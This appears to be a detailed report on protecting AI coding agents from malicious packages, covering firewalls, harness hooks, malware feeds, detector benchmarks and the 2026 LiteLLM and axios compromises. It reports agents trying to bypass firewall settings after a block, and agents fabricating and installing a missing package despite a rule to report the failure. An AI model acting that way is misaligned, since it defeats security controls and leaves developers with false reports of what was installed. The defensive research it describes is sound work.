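Some firewalls explain a block less clearly. Endor Labs' developers at first saw only an error code, which didn't tell them whether a package was malicious or just too new. The company now sends them the reason on Slack, a workplace chat service, but an agent working in the terminal may still see only the code. Semgrep's firewall prints the reason in the terminal, where the agent can read it.

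A firewall can also run without checking packages. If an administrator turns off Semgrep's firewall setting, the proxy keeps running on every machine but allows all packages. Semgrep has a diagnostic command that reports this.

### Why a shell alias may not protect an agent

Because few people would remember to type `scfw run` before every install, Datadog's setup program offers to create an alias, a shortcut that makes `npm` mean `scfw run npm`. Aikido's Safe Chain uses shell functions, which work similarly. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, loads these shortcuts from a startup file when a person opens a terminal.

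Agents often run commands in a shell that does not load the usual startup file. Wu (2026), in *Why alias rm=trash Cannot Stop an AI Agent from rm -rf*, explains that Codex and Claude Code start a new shell of this kind for a command. Wu wanted an alias to stop an agent from permanently deleting files, but found that the alias did not exist in that shell. An alias for a package firewall would fail in the same way. npm would install the package without the check, and neither the agent nor the developer would notice.

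Wu tested only one machine, and the result depends on the harness. A harness that loaded the user's startup file first could keep the alias. Aliases are hard to rely on because a harness update could turn the protection on or off.

Even in a shell that loads them, shortcuts apply only to some commands. Aikido's *Shell Integration* notes that its Python functions don't apply when a command uses the program's full path instead of its name. A script that starts npm itself would normally bypass the shortcut too.

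On build servers, Datadog and Aikido use a more reliable method. They put small stand-in programs called `npm` and `pip` in the first folder where the system looks for programs, which works in any shell and for most scripts. When Datadog's version blocks a package, the build step fails by default, which fits Thomson's advice to stop the build instead of just sending an alert.

But Python projects often use a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own copy of pip. After the environment is activated, pip commands use that copy instead of Datadog's stand-in for the rest of the build step. Datadog tells users to type the `scfw run` prefix themselves in this case. An agent following an ordinary README would not add the prefix unless the developer had told it to.

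### Controls that the agent cannot change

An agent usually has the same permissions as the developer who started it, so it can edit any setting the developer can. At Endor Labs, where most installs came from agent sessions, Powley found several cases in which an agent tried to get around the firewall's settings after being blocked. A separate Endor Labs product stopped these attempts. Powley doesn't give the number of attempts or name the models involved, so the article doesn't show how common this is.

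Companies can make such changes harder with mobile device management (MDM), software that lets administrators configure employees' computers remotely. Endor Labs used it to point package managers at its firewall, and checks whether the settings have changed. The company is also considering comparing the firewall's logs with a record of the programs that ran on each machine. An install that appeared only in the second record would have bypassed the firewall. StepSecurity sells a tool that sets the registry address on each machine and keeps it in place, because a machine that reverts to the public registry unnoticed loses its protection.

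Aikido says that its paid product, Endpoint, intercepts web traffic in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it should not matter how the package manager is configured, which shell the agent uses or how the agent starts npm. Administrators can install Endpoint through mobile device management (MDM) software. Tech.eu's *Aikido launches Endpoint to secure AI-native developer workflows* (2026) gives as one reason for the new product that developers had to install Safe Chain themselves. CrowdStrike says that it can block malicious packages through the security program its customers already have installed on employees' computers.

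The control is most reliable outside the agent's machine. On a build server or in a cloud sandbox, a company can allow connections to its mirror and block all other package servers. Even if the agent then changes npm's settings, it cannot reach another registry.

A network rule would also help with the untrusted servers that most of Bagmar and Saraf's agents accepted. When a project's files name such a server, pip may bypass the mirror and contact it directly, but the rule would block the connection if the server were on the internet. The paid version of Socket Firewall has a similar rule and blocks unknown servers by default, according to Socket's *Enterprise Configuration*. Semgrep's proxy checks only traffic to known registries and lets all other traffic through.

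Network rules are less reliable for laptops because a developer can avoid them by connecting through a phone, as Aikido points out in arguing for its own product. A control on the machine that only an administrator can change is therefore the better choice.

If a firewall blocks a harmless package, somebody has to be able to allow it. An agent that could do so itself might approve malware just to finish its task. Semgrep leaves the decision to an administrator, whose approval lets everyone in the company install that exact version.

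## What can the agent's own software check before the install command runs?

A package firewall checks only the installs that pass through it, and an agent's install may bypass it. The agent's harness is harder to bypass because it runs every command the model proposes. It can run a hook before each command, so the check doesn't depend on an alias or on npm's settings. A hook can also check file edits. Agents often add a package by writing its name and version into the manifest, and a firewall can't check that package until somebody runs an install.

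### How a hook refuses a command

In Claude Code, a developer lists the hook in a settings file, along with the kind of action that should start it, such as a shell command or a file edit. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes what happens when the model proposes a matching command:

1. Claude Code holds the command back and starts the hook.
2. It sends the hook a record of the proposed action, including the full text of the command.
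3. The hook inspects the text and finishes with an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 0 leaves the decision to Claude Code's normal permission rules, and code 2 blocks the command.
4. After a block, the model receives the hook's message as an error, with a label that identifies the hook.

One of Anthropic's example hooks blocks commands that delete files. The model gets an error that ends "Blocked: rm commands are not allowed" and can then try something else. A script in Anthropic's guide to hooks similarly blocks edits to protected files and gives the model the reason. GitHub documents a similar hook for software built on Copilot, and OpenCode, another harness, allows the same thing through plugins.

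These harnesses supply the mechanism, but somebody else has to write the check and keep it working. By default, Claude Code runs the command anyway if the settings file misspells the hook's location, or if the hook crashes or takes too long. Even exit code 1, which most programs use to report failure, does not block the command. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore advises developers to put hooks in front of a short list of allowed commands, a list of forbidden ones and a sandbox, rather than use hooks to replace them. Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has had a setting that blocks the action when the hook fails, and an install check should use it.

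The agent may be able to edit the hook's settings, as with a firewall's, and Claude Code normally picks up such changes during the session. Companies can prevent this by putting the hook in settings that only an administrator controls, because a user's own settings can't turn those hooks off. Hooks in a developer's personal settings also don't carry over to sessions in Anthropic's cloud.

### Seven checks before pip runs

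Bagmar and Saraf wrote a hook of about 400 lines for Claude Code. It reads each command and applies seven checks, but only to pip installs, including those run through uv, a faster tool that accepts pip's commands. The table shows which traps from their main test each check caught.

| Check | Reason to refuse | Traps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name | The name differs from a popular package's by one character, two swapped letters or a separator such as a hyphen | Misspellings and plausible variants |
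| Existence | PyPI has no package with that name | Some of the same misspellings |
| Age | The package's first release is less than 30 days old | None |
| Server | The command names a server other than PyPI and its test site | Dependency confusion; untrusted server on the same machine |
| Requirements file | The file contains a server address | Hidden server address |
| pip configuration | The command gives pip a different configuration file | Build file that redirects pip |
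| Vulnerabilities | The exact version has a known flaw that another release fixes | Version with a known vulnerability |

A single hit blocks the command. The hook sends the model all its warnings and, for a vulnerable version, the lowest version that fixes the flaw. It never changes the command.

The hook caught ten of the eleven scenarios that Bagmar and Saraf gave it. It missed the one in which the project's code printed an error message suggesting an extra package, `data-utils`. The hook checked only the install command, which looked normal because `data-utils` exists on PyPI. Every model refused to install the package in every run. The transcripts show that the models had read the project and noticed that neither the manifest nor the README listed the package, and that the project already contained a module of that name. However, no model refused a vulnerable version, while the hook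 did so by looking the version up.

Bagmar and Saraf call the hook a feasibility demonstration. They tested it on the scenarios they had built it to catch, so the result does not show how it would handle other attacks or an attacker who knew its rules. The hook reads the command instead of the list of packages that the package manager will install. It therefore allows commands such as `uv sync`, which install the packages listed in the project's files without naming them in the command. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that a production version check the final list, as Datadog's wrapper does.

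The published outline of the hook suggests further gaps. The hook checks only pip install commands, so it would presumably allow `make setup`, which the agent was told to run in the project with the redirecting build file. It could catch that trap only if the agent ran pip directly. It would also miss transitive dependencies unless the requirements file lists them. Once an attacker registers a misspelled name, only the similarity and age checks could flag it.

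The hook would be weakest against a hijacked release. LiteLLM's malicious versions would have passed the name and server checks, and also the age check, which uses the date of the package's first release, not the version's. The vulnerability check applies only to exact versions and ignores reports that have no fixed release. A package that was malicious from the start has no fixed release, so the hook would probably let it through even if OSV, the database it uses, listed it as malware. To block known malware, a developer would need to add a malware list to the hook or run a package firewall behind it.

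Bagmar and Saraf also ran the name and server checks on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. The hook flagged five, including tomli, whose name is one letter longer than toml, another real package. This count excludes the other checks.

### A check on the manifest

In some projects, the agent adds packages by editing a manifest instead of naming them in a command. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built YUL, a hook that reads the manifest before the harness saves it and looks up every package in its registry. YUL refuses the edit if the manifest requires an outdated version, allows only a range that excludes the newest release, or names a package that does not exist. It also checks commands that specify a version, but lets `npm install react` pass because npm will fetch the newest release anyway.

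In Sharma and colleagues' example, an agent tries to save a Python requirements file with numpy 1.26.4, a version of pandas below 3 and a package called numpyfast. YUL blocks the edit and sends the model instructions to use numpy 2.5.4, widen the pandas range and replace numpyfast, which is not on PyPI. The agent has to correct all three before YUL accepts the file.

An earlier version of YUL checked only exact versions in files, and it allowed an edit if it couldn't reach a registry. CHAINS, a research project at KTH, tested that version on 20 small tasks in July 2026, and it intervened nine times. In three of the other tasks, Claude had used npm's own install command and already had the newest release.

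For the newer version, Sharma and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, ten each for npm, PyPI, Maven (Java), Cargo (Rust), Go, and GitHub Actions (reusable steps for automated builds). Each task asked for a feature without mentioning a package, for example a Python project for heavy numerical computations. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode each did every task three times with YUL and three times without. The table leaves out runs in which the agent never added the expected package.

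| | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| **Without YUL: outdated version** | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo and Go | 6 of 56 | 5 of 48 |
| npm and PyPI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| **With YUL: outdated version at first** | 42 of 144 runs | 54 of 148 runs |
| Ended on the newest release | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

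The overall rates depend heavily on GitHub Actions, which has no install command to look up the newest version, and both models wrote a version from memory every time there. Excluding those runs, Opus chose an outdated version about 10% of the time and DeepSeek 22%. On Maven, Opus usually looked up the newest version before writing the file, while DeepSeek did so in fewer than half its runs. On npm and PyPI, neither agent chose an outdated version, mostly because they used commands that fetch the newest one. These results don't conflict with Bagmar and Saraf's, because in their tests the vulnerable versions were already in the project's files.

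The agents chose some of the older versions deliberately. Both often used an old release of Kotlin, a programming language, because the project had to work with Java 7. YUL makes no exception for such cases. An outdated version also isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the newest release may be an hour old and malicious, so YUL's rule conflicts with a cooldown. YUL therefore protects against malware only by catching package names that don't exist yet.

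### What an agent does after a refusal

YUL's results are more useful as evidence of how agents respond to a refusal. In 91 of the 96 runs that began with an outdated version, the agent ended up with the newest release. In two of the other five, YUL failed to parse a file fully. In one, Opus kept an older version for compatibility, and in two, DeepSeek did not trust the message.

DeepSeek suspected that YUL's message was a prompt injection in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in two Maven runs. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in something a model reads to make it act against the user's wishes. YUL recommended releases published after DeepSeek's training, and for GitHub Actions it identified them by long strings of characters that the model could not check from memory. In one run DeepSeek wrongly concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". In others it checked the strings against GitHub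 and accepted them.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between the two agents to how the harnesses label the message. Claude Code labels it as coming from a hook, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode returned the same words as an error from its file-writing tool, without mentioning YUL, so they looked like a prompt injection: an instruction of unknown origin inside a tool's output.

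This explanation is plausible, but Sharma and colleagues ran a different model in each harness, so the model could also be the cause. Anthropic warns that Claude's defences against prompt injection may also react if a hook adds background text phrased like a system command, and it recommends plain factual statements. A refusal should therefore probably name the tool that issued it and give the reason. If the model treats the message as the user's own words, the hook's author should also avoid including a package's description, because an attacker may have written it.

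YUL's refusals are also easy for the agent to follow, since they usually include the exact version to use. A refusal of malware can likewise include the correct package or version when the agent misspelled a name or asked for a hijacked release with a safe predecessor. Suggesting a replacement is harder when no other package does what the agent needs. For a hallucinated name, YUL's refusal can only instruct the agent to use a real package. Sharma and colleagues showed YUL blocking a hallucinated name even when the user told Claude Code not to check the registry, but that was a single demonstration.

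There is little other evidence on what agents do after an install is refused. Replit gives no figures for what its agent does after a block, and Powley gives none for the bypass attempts at Endor Labs. Two papers examine similar situations.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that couldn't get a package and had a written rule to report the failure instead of working around it. In one run, the agent considered writing a replacement, recalled the rule and tried the company's internal package index, which it couldn't reach. It then wrote the package itself and installed it, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". In another run, the agent quoted the rule, acknowledged that it should report the failure and wrote the package anyway.

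A package the agent wrote itself isn't malware, but the developer may think the real one is installed. A firewall that checks downloads would not detect it, because the agent downloaded nothing. Nobody had refused these installs on security grounds, so an agent told that a package is malicious might behave differently.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested blocked actions in general by running twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks, with and without the kinds of restrictions that companies use. Under the strictest rules, agents had no administrator rights, could write only to a small part of the file system and could connect only to approved servers. Nobody told the agents about the rules, so blocked actions appeared to them as ordinary errors.

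Every combination solved fewer tasks, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost more, by 16% to 167%. Some agents retried, some looked for another route and some gave up. The additional failures came mostly from runs that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, and rarely from agents that stopped early. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest rules, so some of the loss was unavoidable. The result suggests that a package firewall that returns only an error code may add a lot of time and expense, though Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would reduce them.

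### Why a written instruction is weaker than a hook

It is easier to tell an agent to be careful than to write a hook. Bagmar and Saraf tested this with three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, using a project whose requirements file contained a hidden server address. They tried four prompts, with 15 runs each:

| Instruction | Runs that caught the hidden server |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% |
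| Verify package names and sources, and warn about anything suspicious | 87% |
| Check that all sources are trusted, with the risky pip options named | 93% |

Prompts that described the danger more precisely worked better, but even the most specific one left one run in 15 unprotected. None of the four prompts mentioned versions, so none helped when the version was vulnerable, although one model remarked that the version was "quite old". A developer could include instructions about both sources and versions, but the model could still overlook either.

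A hook runs every time the harness proposes a matching command, and its rules don't depend on the model's attention. Developers can also find a hook's gaps more easily than a prompt's, because they can read and test its code. Bagmar and Saraf didn't run the prompts and the hook side by side on the same model, so their figures don't measure the difference exactly.

In another test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted server in all ten runs. When Bagmar and Saraf then asked it for "a quick security review" of what it had installed, it identified the package as malicious all ten times, but the package's code had already run.

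An instruction can still help after a block, for example by telling the agent to report the refusal and stop. But the agents that wrote their own packages ignored a rule of this kind, so a developer should not rely on the agent's report. In Claude Code, a hook can send its warning directly to the user as well as to the model. If nobody is watching the session, the hook can log each refusal for somebody to check later.

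## Who decides that a package is malicious, and how well?

Most package firewalls look up an existing verdict, so a block can only be as accurate as that verdict. Security companies, cloud providers, registry staff and a few independent analysts produce the verdicts, mostly by running automated detectors on new releases. People check only some of the results.

### From upload to feed

npm does not scan packages before publication, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a new release is available to everyone as soon as somebody uploads it. The scanning happens afterwards. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs one such program for npm and PyPI. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research*, automated detectors look for malicious packages and analysts review the results.

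Whoever finds malware normally reports it to the registry, whose staff can remove the package. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) notes that several researchers may report the same package and that staff answer every report. Removing a package from the registry does not delete copies on other servers. *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study that found up to 72.4% of malicious PyPI packages still on mirror servers after they had been publicly reported.

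Tools therefore need a list of verdicts as well. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has kept a public list called malicious-packages since 2023. The list launched with more than 15,000 reports from OpenSSF's own analysis project, GitHub and the security company Checkmarx, and trusted researchers could add new ones automatically. OSV.dev distributes these reports alongside its records of ordinary vulnerabilities.

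The GitHub Advisory Database is another public source. GitHub detects npm malware itself, and in 2026 it also began importing OpenSSF's reports, which extended its malware advisories to eight package ecosystems. GitHub publishes these advisories without a person reviewing each one, according to its *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. It argues that whether a package is malicious is close to a yes-or-no question, and that a review queue of several days would help the attacker. GitHub's curators do review vulnerability advisories to check which versions have the flaw, and they published 4,101 reviewed advisories in 2025, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*.

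This leaves a risk that a false report about a popular package will spread. GitHub's importer rejects malformed reports and records the source of each one, so staff can withdraw a whole batch at once. If an import would create more advisories than a set limit, it stops, publishes nothing and alerts staff. A real wave of malware could also exceed that limit. The Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 1,000 npm packages in two waves, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). GitHub doesn't give the limit, so it is unclear whether a similar wave would stop the import until someone intervened.

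In the last step, a blocking tool queries the list. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows how the tool sends OSV a package's name, registry and version and receives every matching record. An ID that begins with "MAL-" means malware. LiteLLM's record from the March attack, for example, is MAL-2026-2144.

To test a scanner built on this lookup, Douglas, who works for Cloudsmith, made a harmless dummy package called `reuests`, a name that OSV lists as malware in every version. The lookup returns the same result for the dummy as for the original malicious package. The query must also include the right version. One of Douglas's sample queries is for version 1.4.1 of axios, a popular JavaScript library, but the compromised release was 1.14.1. That query would presumably return no malware record, and a tool such as Datadog's wrapper allows the install when it finds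 no record.

### What one record contains

In July 2026 GitHub reported an npm package called `smart-npv-mcp`. OSV's *Malicious code in smart-npv-mcp (npm)* (2026) contains these main fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ID | MAL-2026-11486 |
| Package and registry | `smart-npv-mcp`, npm |
| Affected version | 1.0.0 |
| Sources | GitHub and Amazon Inspector, each with its own description |
| Evidence | Fingerprint of one file, `lib/report.js` |
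| ID in GitHub's database | GHSA-972c-x84x-rm4f |

The two sources describe the package very differently. Amazon reports that it collects the installer's email address, user name and computer name and sends them to an outside address without disclosing this. GitHub advises treating any computer with the package as fully compromised and replacing every key stored on it. GitHub seems to use this wording for all malware, because it also appears in OSV's *Malicious code in npm-security-testing (npm)* (2026). Amazon also mentions a stored consent file, so the package may have asked some users for permission. A developer might call that intrusive data collection, but a blocking tool receives only a "MAL-" record.

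Other records contain less detail. Amazon's entire description of `npm-security-testing` is that it "was found to contain malicious code". A firewall can block the package on that basis, but it cannot give the agent a reason that anyone could check. Judging by its name, the package could have been an attack or somebody's test. OpenSSF's list deliberately covers a wide range, and Douglas mentions that it includes offensive security tools and protestware (packages altered to make a political point). Verdicts can also come from individuals. OSV's *MAL-2026-1000* (2026), about a PyPI package, credits an independent analyst, Kamil Mańkowski.

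The record for `smart-npv-mcp` lists its publication date as 31 July, the date of GitHub's report, but OpenSSF's collection added that report on 2 August and Amazon's report on 4 August. For two days, a tool that relied on OSV alone would have lacked the verdict already available from GitHub.

### Why the totals differ so much

OSV's *Vulnerability Database* listed 230,545 records for npm and 26,192 for PyPI on 8 November 2026. These include ordinary vulnerabilities, but most of the npm records are about malware. In May, Twinkle, an AI agent that wrote a guest post on Matt Suiche's security blog, searched a downloaded copy of the database for words such as "backdoor". By that rough method, about 214,000 of 219,201 npm records and 12,000 of 20,072 PyPI records concerned malware. The total, about 226,000, is close to the 225,893 OpenSSF reports shown by Vulners, a search service for security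 records.

Those totals are a poor measure of how much dangerous malware there is. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes npm packages published automatically to collect cryptocurrency rewards. CyberInsider notes that they contained no code for stealing credentials or installing backdoors, and SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign* calls the campaign spam. If AWS filed a record for each package, roughly 70% of the npm malware records in May came from this campaign. Analysts are very unlikely to have examined each package separately.

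Companies that sell malware feeds disagree even more. Sonatype counted 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. ReversingLabs counted a little over 10,000 for the same year, according to Security Boulevard. The 45-fold difference is too large for better detection to explain. ReversingLabs' total is smaller than the number of packages in the token-farming campaign alone, so it presumably excludes such spam. Both figures come from the companies themselves, which can use large counts to advertise their products.

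Coverage by registry is more useful to a buyer than the total number of malicious packages identified. In mid-May, AWS had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm and 12 on PyPI. A team whose agents write Python would have gained almost nothing from AWS's contribution then.

### Do different feeds list the same packages?

Two studies from 2024 compared malicious-package feeds, and both found large gaps. For *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 23,400 malicious packages from ten sources, including Snyk, Socket, Datadog and GitHub. Of these packages, 80% appeared in only one source. Just four of Socket's 664 packages appeared in any other source.

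These figures exaggerate the gaps. Zhou and colleagues gathered the names mostly from blogs, web pages and social media, because they had no access to the lists that paying customers use. Their GitHub sample contained only 179 packages, a tiny part of GitHub's database.

Guo and colleagues (2024) compared lists of malicious packages from Snyk, OSV and GitHub with their own database, which they built by having a language model read security reports. For npm, 10,122 packages appeared in all four sources. No PyPI package appeared in all four, although three of the sources had 6,107 in common.

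The databases agree on npm because GitHub publishes most npm verdicts and the others copy them, so four matching records may reflect a single judgment. By GitHub's own figures, more than half of the new npm reports that reach OpenSSF each month come from GitHub's advisories. GitHub now imports OpenSSF's PyPI reports too, so the public lists have probably become more alike since 2024. Copying can also spread wrong verdicts. OpenSSF keeps a folder of withdrawn reports, but a tool that copies new reports and ignores withdrawals would keep blocking a harmless package after its report was withdrawn.

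Commercial feeds such as Semgrep's differ mainly in what the seller adds to the public records. Customers have to trust the additions, because sellers rarely publish the malicious code. None of the packages that Zhou and colleagues collected from Socket came with code, and neither did 91% of those from Phylum, another security company. Datadog publishes the code in its dataset, so outsiders can check its verdicts.

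### Harmless and harmful code call the same functions

An automated detector usually makes the first judgment, because there are too many new releases for people to read them all. Harmless and harmful packages call the same system functions, so no detector can tell from a call alone what the code is for. In JavaScript, for example, `child_process.exec` starts another program. A build tool uses it to compile a component, and malware uses it to give an attacker control of the machine. Guo and colleagues trace most of the differences between detectors to how each one handles this problem.

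Static rules search the code without running it, and the simplest ones match text. OSSGadget, a Microsoft tool, has 133 such patterns, and many of its false alarms come from README files and comments that mention a download program. Datadog's GuardDog also traces data through the code to find sensitive information that ends up in a network request, which is better evidence of theft than reading the information or making a request alone. GENIE, a research tool, is stricter and requires several kinds of system data to go to the same destination.

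Other detectors run the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what it does. The recording shows any network connection the package makes during the run, even if its code is scrambled. But some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, does nothing malicious. Legitimate packages also start programs and download files during installation, so these actions alone don't show that a package is malicious.

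Trained classifiers learn to tell malicious packages from harmless ones using labelled examples. Their developers choose which features of a package to measure, and this choice matters more than the learning method. The SAP classifier measures 140 features, of which 65% are counts of file types. One feature that should indicate danger, the number of suspicious words in the code, was higher in harmless packages than in malicious ones.

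Language models read the code and judge its purpose. In the SocketAI method, a model writes a report, criticises it and then gives a final score. IntelGuard looks for similar malware in a collection distilled from more than 8,000 security reports, and the model then compares the new code with those cases.

### Eleven detectors on the same packages

Detector developers usually test their tools on their own data, so the published scores are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues ran 11 npm detectors, some in several variants, on the same 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages. The malicious versions came from research collections and public advisories, and experts removed the mislabelled ones. The harmless packages were among the most downloaded on npm.

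Recall is the share of malicious packages that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table shows nine of the variants.

| Detector | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model with known cases | 98.24% | 93.82% | 95.98% |
| GuardDog | Static rules | 96.99% | 89.92% | 93.32% |
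| SAP, best variant | Trained classifier | 94.47% | 83.52% | 88.66% |
| ProfMal | Trained classifier | 97.55% | 77.45% | 86.34% |
| SAP, decision tree | Trained classifier | 99.88% | 65.62% | 79.21% |
| Packj with sandbox | Execution | 56.82% | 95.47% | 71.24% |
| Packj without sandbox | Static rules | 50.41% | 98.69% | 66.73% |
| GENIE | Static rules | 99.76% | 46.14% | 63.10% |
| SocketAI | Language model | 98.21% | 44.41% | 61.16% |

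Packj caught nearly all the malware because it flagged almost every package. Without the sandbox, it raised more than 6,200 false alarms on the 7,288 harmless packages. A program that flagged every package would have had a precision of 47% and an F1 score of 64%, a higher F1 than either GENIE or SocketAI. But GENIE would be far more useful than such a program for blocking installs, because almost everything it flags is malware. F1 is therefore a poor way to choose a detector for blocking.

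IntelGuard and SocketAI both used the language model GPT-4.1 mini, but IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to SocketAI's procedure. They say it read at most 20 files per package and led the model to abandon correct verdicts by telling it to criticise its first report. They had to rebuild SocketAI from a research paper, so the result does not apply to the company Socket's commercial service.

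IntelGuard's lead may be smaller than it looks, because its collection of security reports and the test set both cover publicly known malware. If some of the same packages are in both, IntelGuard already had reports describing them as malware. GuardDog may also have had an advantage, because the experts who confirmed the malicious packages looked mainly at the code that GuardDog and OSSGadget had marked.

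A detector that reads only program code misses some malware. In 1,362 of the malicious packages (21.2%), the whole attack was a command in the manifest's install scripts, and the JavaScript files contained nothing harmful. Harmless packages have similar commands. GuardDog also reads the manifest, which partly explains its high score. The tool EMPHunter reads only install scripts and ranks packages by how unusual they are. When Guo and colleagues mixed one malicious package with 111 harmless ones, EMPHunter ranked it first 49% of the time and in the top ten 80% of the time. That is good enough to choose packages for a person to examine but not to block them automatically.

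Of the malicious packages, 72% used install scripts. The malware in the test set dates from 2025 or earlier, so the attackers did not have to deal with npm 12's default block on these scripts. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules produced more than 90% of its detections, and one of them looks for abused install scripts. If attackers move their code into the library itself, as the attackers behind indexed-btree did, GuardDog will probably catch a smaller share of malicious packages.

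The best detectors were also weak on rarer kinds of attack. GuardDog flagged only 7% of the packages that assemble code at runtime and run it, and IntelGuard's recall fell from 98.5% for packages that steal data to 62.5% for packages that tamper with web pages.

### Why trained classifiers get worse with time

The decision-tree version of SAP, a malware classifier, caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023. ProfMal, which dates from 2025, caught 90% of the 2021 malware and 66% of the 2023 malware. Cerebro, another classifier, caught 77% of the malware from 2022 and 27% from 2024–25.

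Attackers have hidden their code less often over time. The share of malware that used any evasion technique fell from 37.8% in the period up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024–25. Malware also became simpler, with the average number of sensitive function calls per package falling from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023. Early malware often collected and sent off a lot of information about the machine, and classifiers learned to recognise that pattern. Later malware often ran a single command, which looks much like an ordinary build step. Attackers had little reason to hide their code because npm did not scan packages before publication.

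Guo and colleagues credit GuardDog's better results on recent malware to updates of its rules, and IntelGuard's steady results to its method, which does not depend on learned surface features. Their test can't fully support either claim, because they ran one version of each tool on packages from all years, which favors tools built or updated after the malware appeared. GuardDog's developers had probably seen malware like that of 2024 when they wrote the rules, and IntelGuard's reports may cover every year in the test. How well either would do on next year's malware is unknown. This gives buyers a reason to ask when the seller last updated a detector. Guo and colleagues suggest retraining classifiers every quarter.

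### What a second detector adds

If a flag from either of two detectors is enough to call a package malicious, recall rises but false alarms add up. Requiring both to agree makes false alarms rare but lets more malware through.

Under the "either" rule, which flags a package if either tool flags it, the best pair was IntelGuard and MalPacDetector, a trained classifier. Their F1 score was 97.02%, about one percentage point higher than IntelGuard alone. Adding Packj to GuardDog under the same rule found 665 more malicious packages but raised 6,015 more false alarms. A second tool is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and not too many of them. Two versions of SAP built on the same 140 features missed almost the same packages, so combining them gained nothing.

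Speed matters as well, because a feed has to process every new release. GuardDog took 2.55 seconds per package and SocketAI 146 seconds. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest screening every package with GuardDog and sending only the ones it flags to a language model. A package then counts as malicious only if both tools flag it, which lowers recall. When GuardDog and IntelGuard had to agree, precision was 99.48% and recall 86.32%, compared with 97.41% recall when either flag was enough. Requiring agreement therefore missed about a tenth of the malware that the either-flag rule caught.

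Whether a person can usefully confirm the flags depends on how many there are. The three experts who checked the test set spent about 287 working hours on 7,787 packages, or a little over two minutes of their combined time per package. They were quick because GuardDog and OSSGadget had marked the suspicious lines and because most of the packages were malicious. In a live feed, however, nearly all new releases are harmless. Even IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless packages, and at that rate 100,000 ordinary releases would produce nearly 1,500 false alarms.

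### A detector's score is not a blocking tool's success rate

GuardDog's real recall is probably lower than 90%, by an unknown amount, because the test set contains only malware that somebody had already found. Packages that fooled every detector and every researcher are missing from it. A firewall with an equally good detector therefore can't be assumed to stop 90% of malicious installs.

The scores also count every malicious package equally. Zhou and colleagues found that most malicious releases were downloaded at most once, while a few compromised versions of popular packages were downloaded an enormous number of times. A detector that missed only one package in a thousand could still miss most of the harm if that one was a release like LiteLLM's.

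A blocking tool can do better than its detector in some ways. Its feed may combine several detectors with reports from outside researchers and human judgement, and the tool can refuse a package for reasons unrelated to its code. But a correct verdict can come too late, and the npm comparison did not measure the delay between a package's release and its verdict.

A fair test would send the same new releases to several commercial feeds as soon as they were published and record when each feed classified them. No independent test of this kind is known, so buyers have only the sellers' own figures for how much malware a particular firewall blocks.

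## How long is a malicious release available before it is known, and does waiting help?

A firewall that relies on a malware list lets a new malicious release through until someone identifies it and it is added to the list. For popular packages this usually takes minutes or hours. The damage depends on how many people install the release in the meantime. Two attacks in March 2026, on LiteLLM and then on axios a week later, left records detailed enough to estimate that number.

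### Two attacks in March 2026

The axios attackers spent about two weeks targeting the package's lead maintainer. They posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then held a video meeting, during which a message claimed that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and access to the npm account. This description comes from the maintainer, and Solar Designer (2026) copied it to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*.

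The malware was in `plain-crypto-js`, a package that the two malicious axios versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, depended on, according to Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package*. The axios versions themselves contained no malware. Socket found that the attackers had published a clean version of `plain-crypto-js` 18 hours before the malicious one, presumably so that the package would not look brand new.

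The table compares the main axios release with the first LiteLLM release. The LiteLLM publication time comes from LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, the delays after publication come from PyPI, and the date of the axios feed record comes from OSV's *MAL-2026-2307* (2026).

| | axios 1.14.1, 31 March | LiteLLM 1.82.7, 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 00:21 UTC | 10:39 UTC |
| First outside detection or report | About 01:00, 39 minutes later | 1 hour 19 minutes after upload |
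| Record in a public malware feed | Dated 03:15, 2 hours 54 minutes later | PyPI and LiteLLM give no time |
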